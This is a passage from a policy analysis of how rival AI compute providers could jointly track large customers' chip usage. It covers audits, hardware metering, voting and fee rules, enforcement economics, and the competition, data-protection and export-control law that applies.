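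An ordinary audit can detect whether a provider entered false figures in the joint calculation. The auditor compares the table whose hash the provider logged with invoices and payments, then checks that the provider entered the same figures in the calculation. An audit also identifies who cheated, which can't be determined from a joint total. The auditor can examine one provider at a time without showing its customers to the others. If a provider has only twenty customers above the minimum size, the auditor should check all of them, because checking five at random would leave a three-in-four chance of missing a single false entry.

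A provider might leave a customer out of the table, so the auditor should also compare the table with the total capacity of the provider's chips. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, which gives 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If customers, internal projects and idle time account for only 60 million, the auditor can ask about the missing 12 million, equal to nearly 17,000 chips running all month. The auditor needs purchase records for the chips and an understanding of data centres, but no new technology. A provider could still hide a customer's use by exaggerating its idle time or internal use.

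Hardware attestation could eventually make such exaggeration harder. A chip with this feature leaves the factory with a secret key, which it uses to sign details about itself, such as its identity and the software that controls it. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had a form of attestation since the H100, but mainly to assure customers that the cloud company can't read their data. A federation would want signed readings of how much each chip has computed.

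No chip was ready to provide these readings in a trustworthy form in 2026. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations, but that its counters are meant for finding faults and can be accessed by the software that controls the chip, so a dishonest provider might alter them. One proposal would add about 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each to every chip, for a total of at most 400 million, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. Nobody has shown how much this would slow the chip down.

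Ansari judges that tamper-resistant metering still needs research, whereas know-your-customer checks could be ready soon. According to an estimate Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the metering hardware and another 4 years to deploy it widely. If they started at the end of 2026, it would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. It may arrive sooner if AI speeds up chip design, but providers would still have to replace millions of existing chips. Auditors will have to rely mainly on invoices for at least the next few years.

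Proving more detailed facts, such as what data a customer trained on, is also some way off. Heim and colleagues thought providers might let customers prove such facts without revealing the data, but only after further research.

### Hidden names, outsiders and upkeep

Auditors and signed readings do little to help if one customer uses several names. Suppose a developer rents 4 units through one company, 5 through another and 3 through a third, each with a different registered owner. Private set intersection finds no match, and the joint calculation returns three small totals, all correct. The LEI register helps only if its ownership records are true. Members would have to look for other connections, such as a shared bank account, the same engineers logging in, or data moving between the accounts.

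Aurora's results are most relevant to compute when providers are looking for a hidden network, because pooling records does seem to help them find one. Providers can add up a known customer's use without a pool. A federation without a central database should expect to miss some well-disguised customers that a database would reveal. It could miss fewer by privately comparing bank account numbers and login addresses as well as LEIs, but customers would lose some privacy and there would be more false matches.

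A simpler gap arises when a provider never joins the federation. Without C, A and B would calculate a total of 9 and see nothing wrong. Singapore's central bank expected criminals to move to banks outside COSMIC, so it planned to watch for such moves and warn the banks concerned. Member providers could not give similar warnings about a customer who had never used any of them, because they would have no record of that customer.

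Lastly, someone has to maintain the software. In an ordinary database, employees often catch mistakes when they notice an absurd figure. In secure computation nobody sees the inputs, so a programming error could produce wrong totals for months. Members could guard against this by including a few invented customers with known totals in every run. They would also have to replace secret keys and fix security flaws, and they would need to install updates at the same time because a member with an old version might produce shares that are incompatible with the others'. One large provider could write the first version and let the others inspect the code, but its engineers would still need time to help when the monthly run fails.

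## Who would decide, pay and enforce if no one is in charge?

Even with good software, members of a federation have to agree on when to change a formula, who pays the auditor and what to do about a member that entered false figures. In a single company, managers would settle these questions by giving orders, but compute providers would have to settle them with competitors, some of them dozens of times larger than others.

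Suppose the ten members of a federation own 40%, 20%, 12%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 2%, 2% and 1% of its chips. These shares are invented, but real providers differ in size even more.

### Who gets how many votes?

Under unanimity, a member with 1% of the chips can block a change as easily as a member with 40%. This favours whoever likes the current rules. Agreement also gets harder as the group grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, ten members would all accept it 60% of the time, and twenty only 36%. Companies may still insist on unanimity at first, because then nobody can impose a duty on them. For numerical rules, each member could name the strictest standard it would accept, and the group could adopt the least strict of these. This procedure worked well in the coalition experiments of Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm.

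Giving each member one vote favours the small members. The six smallest own 20% of the chips but could outvote the four that own 80%. They might, for example, vote for expensive checks that apply only above a size they will never reach. The physics grids use equal votes, but their members don't compete for customers.

If votes follow capacity, the largest member has more influence than its 40% of the votes suggests, because it needs only one of the next two largest members to win a simple majority. For any member, the other nine can vote yes or no in 512 combinations. The largest member's vote would decide the result in 442 of these (86%), and the smallest member's in 6 (about 1%). With equal votes and a majority of six, each member's vote would decide the result in 25% of combinations. Real votes aren't random, so these figures measure the opportunity to decide a vote more than actual influence.

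Some online organisations already weight each person's vote by the number of digital tokens they hold. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ways to govern AI resources collectively, that the rich can capture such votes and that turnout is often low. Votes weighted by computing capacity could have the same problems, and small cloud providers could soon stop reading the proposals.

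A double majority avoids the worst problems of both systems. For example, a change could require the support of at least six members that together own more than half of the chips. The six smallest could no longer pass a change by themselves, and the largest would need five others. But any five members could still block a change, and so could the largest with either the 20% or the 12% member.

Larger members would have more influence under any voting rule, because any member can leave. The joint totals would lose 1% of the chips if the smallest member left and 40% if the largest did, and the others will keep this in mind when the largest objects to something. A delay between a vote and the date the change takes effect would at least give an outvoted member time to consider whether to stay.

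### Who pays for a $5 million audit?

Suppose a shared audit of all ten members costs $5 million a year. The table compares three ways to divide the bill.

| Rule | Member with 40% of the chips | Member with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Fees by capacity | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Half equal, half by capacity | $1.25 million | $275,000 |

Equal fees are simple, but they make the smallest member pay 40 times as much per chip as the largest and could keep very small companies out. At the rent assumed earlier of $2 an hour per chip, a cloud with 2,000 chips takes in at most $35 million a year, so a $500,000 fee would be at least 1.4% of its revenue.

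Charging fees by capacity is easier on small members but encourages every member to understate its size, since each percentage point it hides saves it $50,000. Allocating votes by capacity encourages members to overstate their size. Using the same figure for both would partly cancel these incentives, although a hyperscaler would surely care more about votes than about $50,000. The mixed rule probably matches the cost of the work most closely, because an auditor has to learn each company's systems before counting its chips.

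The ten members don't need a common fund for this, because the auditor can sign a separate contract with each member and bill each one directly. If the largest member refuses to pay its $2 million, the auditor can pursue it under their contract, and the other nine don't have to cover the shortfall.

Members could also contribute staff time instead of money. If an experienced engineer or auditor costs $250,000 a year, the audit's cost equals a year's work by 20 people. If contributions were split by capacity, the largest member would lend eight people for the year and the smallest would lend one person for about ten weeks. This suits public supercomputing centres, which often have skilled staff but little spare cash. However, quality may suffer, because a member can send the people it needs least and get the same credit per hour as it would for its best engineer. Members also won't want rivals'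 staff to see their customer files, so lent staff are better suited to shared software and training than to inspections.

Members take turns doing the small administrative jobs. Each one runs the secretariat for a year, pays for it from its own budget, and then passes the files to the next. No member accumulates much power this way, and the federation doesn't need permanent staff.

But rotation loses experience. With ten members and one-year terms, each company's turn comes once a decade. If 15% of its staff leave each year, the person who did the job last time has only about a 20% chance of still being there. New staff won't know why a formula has an odd exception or which member always files late. Some years the work will fall to a company with one overworked compliance officer, and at some point to a member that the others suspect of cheating. Longer terms help, as does having the next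 host work alongside the current one for several months.

### Punishing a cheat costs the punisher

Someone also has to act when a member stops checking its customers. Suppose that proving this and cutting the member off costs $3 million, including lawyers and lost business, and that the pressure makes the member start checking again. Each of the other nine then gains $1 million. The group is $6 million better off, but a member that pays the whole cost alone loses $2 million, so each would rather leave it to another.

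*Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that members who cooperate but don't punish free riders do better than those who do both. Punishment is itself a public good, so members have an incentive to leave it to others, just as they do with cooperation. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

People punish anyway, at least in laboratory experiments. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute them to a project. Every contributed token paid each member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, but a student who contributed nothing while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

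The students also played ten rounds with a second stage, in which they saw what each group member had contributed and could assign penalty points. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. In some sessions the groups stayed together throughout, while in others the experimenters reshuffled them every round.

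| Average contribution (out of 20) | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Punishment reversed the usual decline in contributions. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of students gave all their tokens in the last round when they could punish each other, while 53% of the same students gave nothing when they couldn't. Students in these groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average. A penalty of that size would cut the free rider's 44 tokens to about 14, far less than the 32 earned by cooperating. In the next round, 89% of penalized students in these groups raised their contribution.

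In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Stable groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and reshuffled groups only from the ninth. By the last round, stable groups earned roughly 20% more with punishment, and reshuffled groups 10% more.

Fehr and Gächter think anger explains much of this. In a separate questionnaire, people imagined meeting someone who had given 2 tokens when the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18. Their median anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. How much anger would affect a company's decisions is unclear, since a lawyer would probably advise against cutting off a useful supplier for that reason.

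### When the cheat hits back

The students never learned who had punished them and had no separate opportunity to retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage, in which anyone who had received points could spend money to punish the people who had assigned them. In reshuffled groups, players retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments, and most of the benefit disappeared.

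The size of the effect is uncertain. Nikiforakis reports that average contributions rose from 3.59 tokens without punishment to 3.77 with both punishment and retaliation, a gain of only 5%. But the averages for the three sessions, which had 12 students each, work out at about 5.0, a gain of 40%. Both figures are well below the 211% gain that Fehr and Gächter found, though the gap is narrower with the 51% gain in Nikiforakis's own control group, which could punish but not retaliate. Contributions also fell over time, and giving nothing was the most common choice in the last round, which supports the paper's conclusion. Engelmann and Nikiforakis later let people punish and avenge punishment with very few restrictions, and found no sign that groups' earnings grew over time compared with groups that couldn't punish at all.

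Companies make decisions in meetings, but one experiment gives no reason to expect that groups retaliate less than individuals do. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025), 336 students made decisions either alone or in teams of three after a one-minute online chat. The option to punish raised contributions slightly in both cases, but the increase was not statistically significant. People who had punished low contributors faced retaliation about as strong as people who had punished high ones. The chat records showed that teams retaliated purely for emotional reasons. Three students chatting for a minute are very different from a corporate board, so the result may not apply to companies.

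Compute providers would have many ways to retaliate. A hyperscaler that received a bad review from a small cloud could stop renting from it without giving a reason. Members might also punish the wrong company, because their evidence is poor. *The cost of noise* reports an experiment in which people with unreliable information spent more than twice as much as usual on punishing those who had contributed more than the punisher, and punished the worst free riders less often.

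Some findings are more encouraging. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* found that groups whose members could talk to each other contributed and earned more, whether or not retaliation was possible. In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran experiments in southern Europe, where free riders often punish cooperators. This damaged cooperation in the standard game, but when the lowest contribution determined everyone's result, sanctions worked well and people used them less. Customer checks are mostly a weakest-link task like this, so members may tolerate sanctions for them more readily than for compute accounting.

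People may also prefer to hire someone to do the punishing. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), participants could punish each other or pay in advance for a third party, such as a sheriff, to do it, even if nobody misbehaved. Most chose the third party, provided it also punished cooperators who hadn't paid for it. A federation that did the same would have a common fund and an office with power over its members, which is very close to central management.

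### Why a team cannot easily fine itself

Economic theory also supports involving an outsider. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) examines teams whose joint output can be observed but whose members' individual effort cannot. If such a team divides all its output among its members, no way of dividing it can give every member a full incentive to work.

The ten-provider example from earlier shows why. If one provider stops monitoring, the group loses $10 million in benefits, but that provider loses only $1 million of it. To have the right incentive, each provider would have to bear the whole $10 million loss when it stops monitoring.

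Let *x* be the team's output and *sᵢ(x)* the part that member *i* receives. A member has full incentives if it loses a dollar for each dollar it fails to produce, so *sᵢ* must rise by 1 when *x* rises by 1. For all *n* members to have full incentives, total payments would have to rise by *n*. But the payments add up to *x*, so their total can rise by only 1, and both conditions hold only when *n* = 1.

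This short argument leaves out payment rules that jump at certain levels, such as a bonus for reaching a target. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) extends the proof to those rules. If output falls slightly, any member might be to blame, so each member's payment has to fall by enough to have deterred that member. With ten members, their combined payments must fall by about ten times as much as the output did. A team that shares out everything it produces can't do this, because it must pay the remaining money to its members.

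Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider collect the penalty. Suppose each of the ten providers deposits $2.5 million with an outsider, who keeps all the deposits if the joint benefit falls below $100 million. A provider that keeps monitoring gains $7 million and gets its deposit back, while one that stops gains $9 million but loses its deposit, which leaves $6.5 million. Each provider is therefore better off monitoring. If the providers instead divided the forfeited $25 million among themselves, each would get its $2.5 million back and there would be no penalty.

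The outsider then profits when the team fails. It could secretly pay one provider $1 million to stop monitoring, which would leave that provider with $7.5 million instead of $7 million and the outsider with $24 million. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) argue in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* that this temptation helps explain why businesses seldom use such schemes and pay for supervision instead. A charity with no connection to the industry might be a safer recipient than a bank.

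Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that Holmstrom's scheme can fail when members dislike risk. Rasmusen examines an alternative that keeps the money inside the team, in which every member but one pays a heavy penalty if output is too low. This can work in theory, but a board of directors seems unlikely to agree to it.

The theorem is less damaging to compute providers than it first appears, because it depends on seeing only the joint result. *Joint Production in Teams* shows how much difference extra measurements can make. A team that shares out all its output can almost always have full incentives if

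**total number of choices members make / (members − 1) < number of separate results**

For ten members that each choose one level of effort, the threshold is 10/9, so one result is not enough but two separate results would be. A collective deposit is ruled out in any case, because nobody can measure how many disasters a federation prevented. But an auditor can count how many of one provider's large customers went through a proper check. A federation with no common fund should focus on gathering this kind of evidence about individual members. Once members know who failed, they can withhold something from that company alone.

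### Ostrom's eight principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources, such as irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and groundwater basins, without a government or private owner in charge. Some of their arrangements had lasted for centuries. It is hard to keep people out of such resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. In 1990 Ostrom set out eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share.

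| Principle | What it would mean for compute providers | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who belongs and which chips count | Well, apart from resold capacity |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with burdens that match benefits | Lighter duties and fees for small clouds | Well, if members agree on fees |
| Those affected can help change the rules | Members vote | Partly, since customers and the public don't |
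| Monitors who answer to the members | Auditors report to all members | Well for chip-hours, less well for customer checks |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Steps between a reminder and expulsion | Poorly so far |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A small panel of members | Nothing exists, but it would be easy to set up |
| Governments respect the right to organise | Competition authorities allow the exchange | Uncertain |
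| Nested layers for large systems | Groups of small clouds inside a wider federation | Well |

Researchers have started to apply these principles to AI. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) interprets them as ways to make cooperation worthwhile within a group, so that its members compete less destructively, but the argument is theoretical and the paper does not test it on real companies. Garrido-Merchán rates how far existing institutions have put each principle into practice for data, computing power, models, evaluation and energy. Monitoring scores well for computing power because chips are easy to count. Graduated penalties are among the weakest areas in all five. For example, a group that trains a model jointly usually has no penalty for misbehaviour short of expulsion. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgement, not measurements.

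The missing steps matter because members hesitate to impose a penalty that seems too severe. If expulsion is the only option, a member that files its report two weeks late will go unpunished, and so might one that files six months late. Small penalties are also more useful when the evidence is uncertain, since they do less harm to a company that turns out to be innocent.

Ostrom's cases were mostly local communities, while compute providers are global competitors. Farmers who share a canal see each other's fields every day and expect their children to depend on the same water. They can't easily leave, and newcomers are rare. The number of AI clouds that SemiAnalysis tracks grew by two-thirds in about a year, and a community growing that quickly would have trouble maintaining shared customs. Farmers who overuse a canal also run short of water themselves, whereas a careless compute provider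 mostly puts other people at risk.

The objection is weaker for the largest providers because they are few, rent from each other and are unlikely to disappear soon. Ostrom's answer for larger systems was polycentric governance, in which several overlapping bodies each have some authority and no single one is in charge. Hyperscalers, specialised AI clouds and public supercomputing centres could each have their own group with its own fees and penalties, as long as all three used the same record format and took part in the joint calculation. A dispute in one group would then not stop the other two. But warnings can get lost between groups, and a customer that splits its work might deliberately pick one provider from each.

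Europe already has nested computing bodies. Garrido-Merchán cites EuroHPC, in which a joint EU body links national supercomputing centres. But EuroHPC is publicly funded, and the paper finds that public computing programmes of this type give their users little say. EuroHPC is therefore better evidence that nested bodies can work than that they can work without central management.

### Suppliers, customers and lenders

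A federation may not have to do all the enforcement itself. Every provider depends on companies that sell it chips, buy its services or lend it money, and any of them can attach conditions to a contract.

Nvidia may already have set conditions for cloud companies that use its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* summarises a Financial Times report of November 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud companies worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers and to track the proportion. The rule covered only new contracts. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, Nvidia introduced it during the summer, and also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its chips by more than half this year. A Singapore cloud company complained that strict enforcement would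 hurt its business. Nvidia's public statement neither confirmed nor denied the rule, and The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* notes that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story.

If the report is right, one supplier, Nvidia, changed the record-keeping of cloud companies around the world within a few months, without a treaty, a vote or a fund. It could presumably also require them to identify their large customers and share warnings. But Nvidia gave the instruction only by word of mouth, so a cloud company can't look up what counts as a Chinese customer or appeal against a decision. The limit is also rather loose, since a company that earns $100 million from Chinese customers needs only about $104 million from others to meet it. And a supplier will choose conditions that suit its own business and its relations with Washington. Later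 in November the US government issued its own restrictions on remote access to chips, described in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. These restrictions may make Nvidia's condition largely redundant.

Nvidia's influence also depends on chips being scarce, because a cloud company waiting for them will accept almost any terms. Nvidia has far less influence over Google, which designs many of its own chips.

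Large customers could require their providers to join the federation. A bank or government agency would have a fairly good reason to do so, because a provider that checks its other customers is less likely to be renting machines to someone trying to break in. The biggest AI developers have more buying power but mixed motives, because they would like their rivals to be watched but would also be asking their own suppliers to add up how much compute they use. The most useful buyers are probably the hyperscalers, which could, as suggested earlier, rent only from small clouds that monitor their customers.

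Lenders come closest to Holmstrom's outsider. Suppose a small cloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips, and its interest rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point if the federation suspends it. A suspension would then cost the cloud an extra $2.5 million a year, more than the $2 million that free-riding saves in the ten-provider example. The money leaves the group, and only the company at fault pays. The lender profits a little from a breach, but it has much more to lose if the borrower fails.

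Lenders might not bother to require oversight, because a disaster that a customer causes with rented chips might not affect whether the loan is repaid. A borrower could also go to a bank that doesn't require it. The arrangement would have the most effect on young companies that buy chips with borrowed money, and little effect on a hyperscaler.

### A minimal design

The ten providers could begin with something like this, using the methods described in earlier sections.

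| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| When does it start? | When nine of the ten have signed |
| What do members record? | Daily chip-hours for every customer with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, under its legal entity identifier |
| What do they share? | A secret joint calculation each month, and warnings about dangerous customers within a day |
| Who decides? | All members for the main text, and six members with over half of the chips for the annexes, with 90 days' notice of any change |
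| Who pays? | Each member pays its own staff and its own auditor, which the members draw by lot from an agreed list |
| Who keeps the records? | Two members at a time, for two years each, with one of them changing every year |
| Who settles disputes? | Three members with no stake in the case, drawn by lot, within 30 days |
| What happens after a breach? | A notice to all members, then loss of commercial warnings after one month, then public suspension after three |

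The 1,000-chip minimum keeps ordinary business customers out of the system. A customer could stay just below it at all ten providers, but would then have fewer than 10,000 chips and, on the earlier assumptions, would need about eleven months to reach 10^26 operations.

Penalties follow automatically from a missed report or a failed audit, so no member has to accuse another and invite retaliation. A suspended member can return after it passes a new audit. The federation publishes suspensions but never collects fines. Chip suppliers, customers and lenders decide how to respond to each suspension.

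The arrangement is most likely to fail because its largest member loses interest. That member can do without commercial warnings, doesn't need the lenders, and is too important for the other nine to easily stop doing business with it. If it stopped sharing its records, a customer could rent all 38,000 chips from it and none would appear in the joint total. The other members can best protect themselves by giving it reasons to stay, which may mean giving it more influence over the rules than its votes alone would.

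Auditors are the next weak point. Assigning them by lot stops a member from choosing a lenient one, but a large auditing firm will still hope to sell other services to the member it audits. It could pass a provider that rarely carries out its documented customer checks, and the automatic penalties would never begin. Other members would catch some of these cases by submitting fictitious customer applications, if they kept doing so after the initial enthusiasm faded.

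The arrangement seems more likely to fail through slow neglect than open revolt. A new pair of record keepers might miss a deadline, nobody might have time to install a needed software update, and a late report might get a friendly extension instead of a notice. These lapses would not attract public attention, and members could still be attending meetings two years after everyone had stopped trusting the monthly totals.

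## What does the law allow, forbid or already require?

The ten providers in the minimal design would need legal advice before they ran their first joint calculation. They are competitors, and competition law restricts what competitors may tell each other. Other laws protect their customers' data. Since 19 November 2026, US export rules have also required some providers to know who their customers are, and sometimes who those customers' own customers are.

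### What may competitors tell each other?

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union does much the same. Neither law bans all exchanges of information between companies, but companies that know each other's prices, spare capacity or customers can stop competing without agreeing to. American courts usually weigh the harm of an exchange against its benefits. The EU treats some exchanges, such as those about future prices or planned capacity, as illegal without proof that they had any effect. EU fines can reach up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and a company that wins a private antitrust case in the United States can recover three times its losses.

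| What members might exchange | Legal risk | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Rental prices and discounts | Very high | Leaving them out |
| Spare or planned capacity | High | Giving it only to an outside auditor |
| Named customers and their chip-hours | High | Including only the largest customers and revealing only whether a total exceeds the threshold |
| Warnings about false identities or stolen cards | Fairly low | Sending facts without advice on what to do |
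| An agreement to refuse a customer | Very high | Letting each member decide alone |
| Formulas and classifiers | Low | Offering them to non-members too |

The minimal design therefore needs some changes. Votes weighted by each member's share of the chips would show competitors how fast each member is growing, so an auditor should count the votes and keep the shares secret. The two members that keep the records should not hold sensitive ones, because having an independent party handle them is one of the usual safeguards. A provider that sends a rival a fictitious customer application may receive the rival's price quote, so an outside firm could send these applications instead.

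Delay and aggregation, the other usual safeguards, work poorly for joint oversight. From 1996, US authorities had a rule of thumb for surveys among hospitals, which other industries also followed. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. One customer's total across three providers would fail both limits on aggregation, because it combines only three companies' data and at least one of them must contribute a third or more. With a three-month delay, members would learn about a 90-day training run only after it had finished. The Justice Department withdrew the rule of thumb in 2023, so meeting its conditions would no longer guarantee safety.

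A 1925 US Supreme Court decision is more encouraging. In the early 1920s, building contractors could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price without having to buy it. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers and took all of it if the price rose. The manufacturers began telling each other about these contracts, and the Court allowed this because they were preventing fraud and had not agreed on whom to supply. Compute providers also can't see what a customer has ordered from other sellers. But they would be sharing information mostly to protect the public rather than themselves, and a modern court might see that as a job for the government.

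The closest EU case concerned Spanish banks that shared a register of borrowers' debts. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not identify the lenders, and every lender can use it on equal terms. A compute federation would have trouble meeting the first condition, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute. It could meet the other two. Reserving warnings for members conflicts with equal access, but opening membership to any provider on fair terms might be enough.

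### Refusing a customer together

A joint refusal to serve someone carries more legal risk than an exchange of information. In the 1930s a group of American dress makers, the Fashion Originators' Guild, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. It sent inspectors to shops, audited its members' books, fined members who broke its rules and had its own tribunal. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Guild and held that its methods would have been illegal even if the copying had been illegal.

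A compute federation would also have auditors, penalties and a panel for disputes. The crucial difference is that its members would not agree to turn anyone away. A member that receives a warning should make its own decision and write down its reasons, because ten refusals within a day of the same warning could look like an agreement. A wrongly refused customer that loses $20 million could claim $60 million.

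The same problem affects a policy of hyperscalers renting only from small clouds that monitor their customers. One hyperscaler can usually adopt this policy on its own. If several adopt it together, a small cloud that loses their business could argue that they organised a boycott.

Companies can ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan under antitrust law. In 2000 it told a research group for electricity companies that it would not challenge a plan to exchange information about cyberattacks but not about prices. In 2014 it gave a similar answer about a platform open to many industries. That year it and the Federal Trade Commission also said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

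There appears to be no antitrust exemption or official guidance for AI safety cooperation in the United States or Europe. A federation could ask the Justice Department for a letter about its plans, but the letter would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. It would probably get the clearest answer by describing one narrow exchange of information, such as a monthly yes-or-no report about customers with more than 1,000 chips.

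### Customers' confidentiality and personal data

Large customers usually have confidentiality clauses in their contracts. A provider could change its standard terms to allow joint oversight, but the biggest developers negotiate their own contracts and could refuse the change. Those contracts also last for years, so a federation might start without some of the customers it most wants to count.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose. They generally may not reveal the contents of customers' files to anyone. Records about a customer, such as its name and hours of use, have weaker protection. A provider may give these records to another company but usually may not volunteer them to the government. The exceptions include emergencies in which someone could die or be seriously injured.

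American law therefore makes it easier to tell a competitor about a suspicious customer than to tell the government. This favours a federation over voluntary reporting. But a laboratory that a government agency runs directly may count as part of the government, so a private cloud company would need legal advice before sending it customer records. Most US national laboratories have private or university operators, which may avoid the problem.

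The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects information about people, so it does not normally apply to the statement that a company, Harbour AI Ltd, rented 20,000 chips for a month. It does apply to the names of Harbour's owners, its engineers' logins and the address of whoever opened the account, the details that help link a customer's different identities. A provider needs a legal basis to share them, most likely a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person, and may share only what it needs for that purpose.

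Scrambling the names helps, but the GDPR may still apply to the data. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that scrambled data can be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Members of a compute federation would often be able to identify people, since they would match records to recognise customers they already have. The Dutch banks' utility also scrambled its names and still faced legal problems.

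### A cyber law that expires on 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest American law to the protection a federation would want. It covers the exchange of defensive measures and of "cyber threat indicators", technical signs of an attack such as the attacker's internet address. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies when companies share with each other as well as with the government. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (2026) lists limits on liability, an exemption from public records requests and protection for legally privileged material among the Act's protections. The Act also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law.

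The Act's future is uncertain. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for a few months at a time. The February 2026 extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. The latest extension lasts until 11 December 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

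The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has insisted that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the Act lapses, its protections will cover only exchanges made before the lapse.

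Even a permanent Act would cover only part of joint oversight. If a customer used rented chips to break into a hospital, providers could share the technical details of the attack. The Act would not cover sharing a customer's chip-hours, because they are not a sign of an attack. The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets security duties for cloud companies among others, also encourages voluntary sharing of information about cyber threats and has the same gap.

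Congress could fill the gap with a similar law for compute. The law would have to define which records providers may exchange, for what purpose and above what size, and protect that exchange from antitrust and confidentiality claims. The 2015 Act shows that Congress can agree on such a law, but also that an expiry date is risky, because a company's lawyers may hesitate to approve a permanent system if its legal protection could end within months.

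### Attempts to make clouds check their customers

The US government has tried for years to make customer checks compulsory. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department published a draft rule to carry out both orders. It would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their owners, keep the records and describe their procedures to the government every year.

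The draft rule would in effect have made providers check all their customers, because they can't otherwise tell which ones are foreign. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule, and no final version seems to have followed. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required similar checks by anyone who rented out enough chips to train a very large model. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, left out the provider checks.

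Some Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips rented them in other countries. The Remote Access Security Act would extend US export controls to foreign users who reach such chips over a network. *US House moves to extend AI chip export controls to the cloud* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It had not become law by mid-November, when the Commerce Department acted without it.

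### The remote-access rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published the rule on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

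The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. For each chip,

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits**

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either rate, in trillions, by its bit length gives a TPP of 15,832. TPP therefore avoids the problem of different precisions in compute accounting, and it needs no assumption about utilisation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

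Renting 758 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost a customer about $13 million a year. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips would take more than twelve years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than those joint oversight is mainly meant to find. The rule is also based on how much hardware a customer can use, not how much computation it has done. A federation that records only customers with 1,000 chips or more would miss some customers the rule covers, and its members abroad would probably want a minimum nearer 700.

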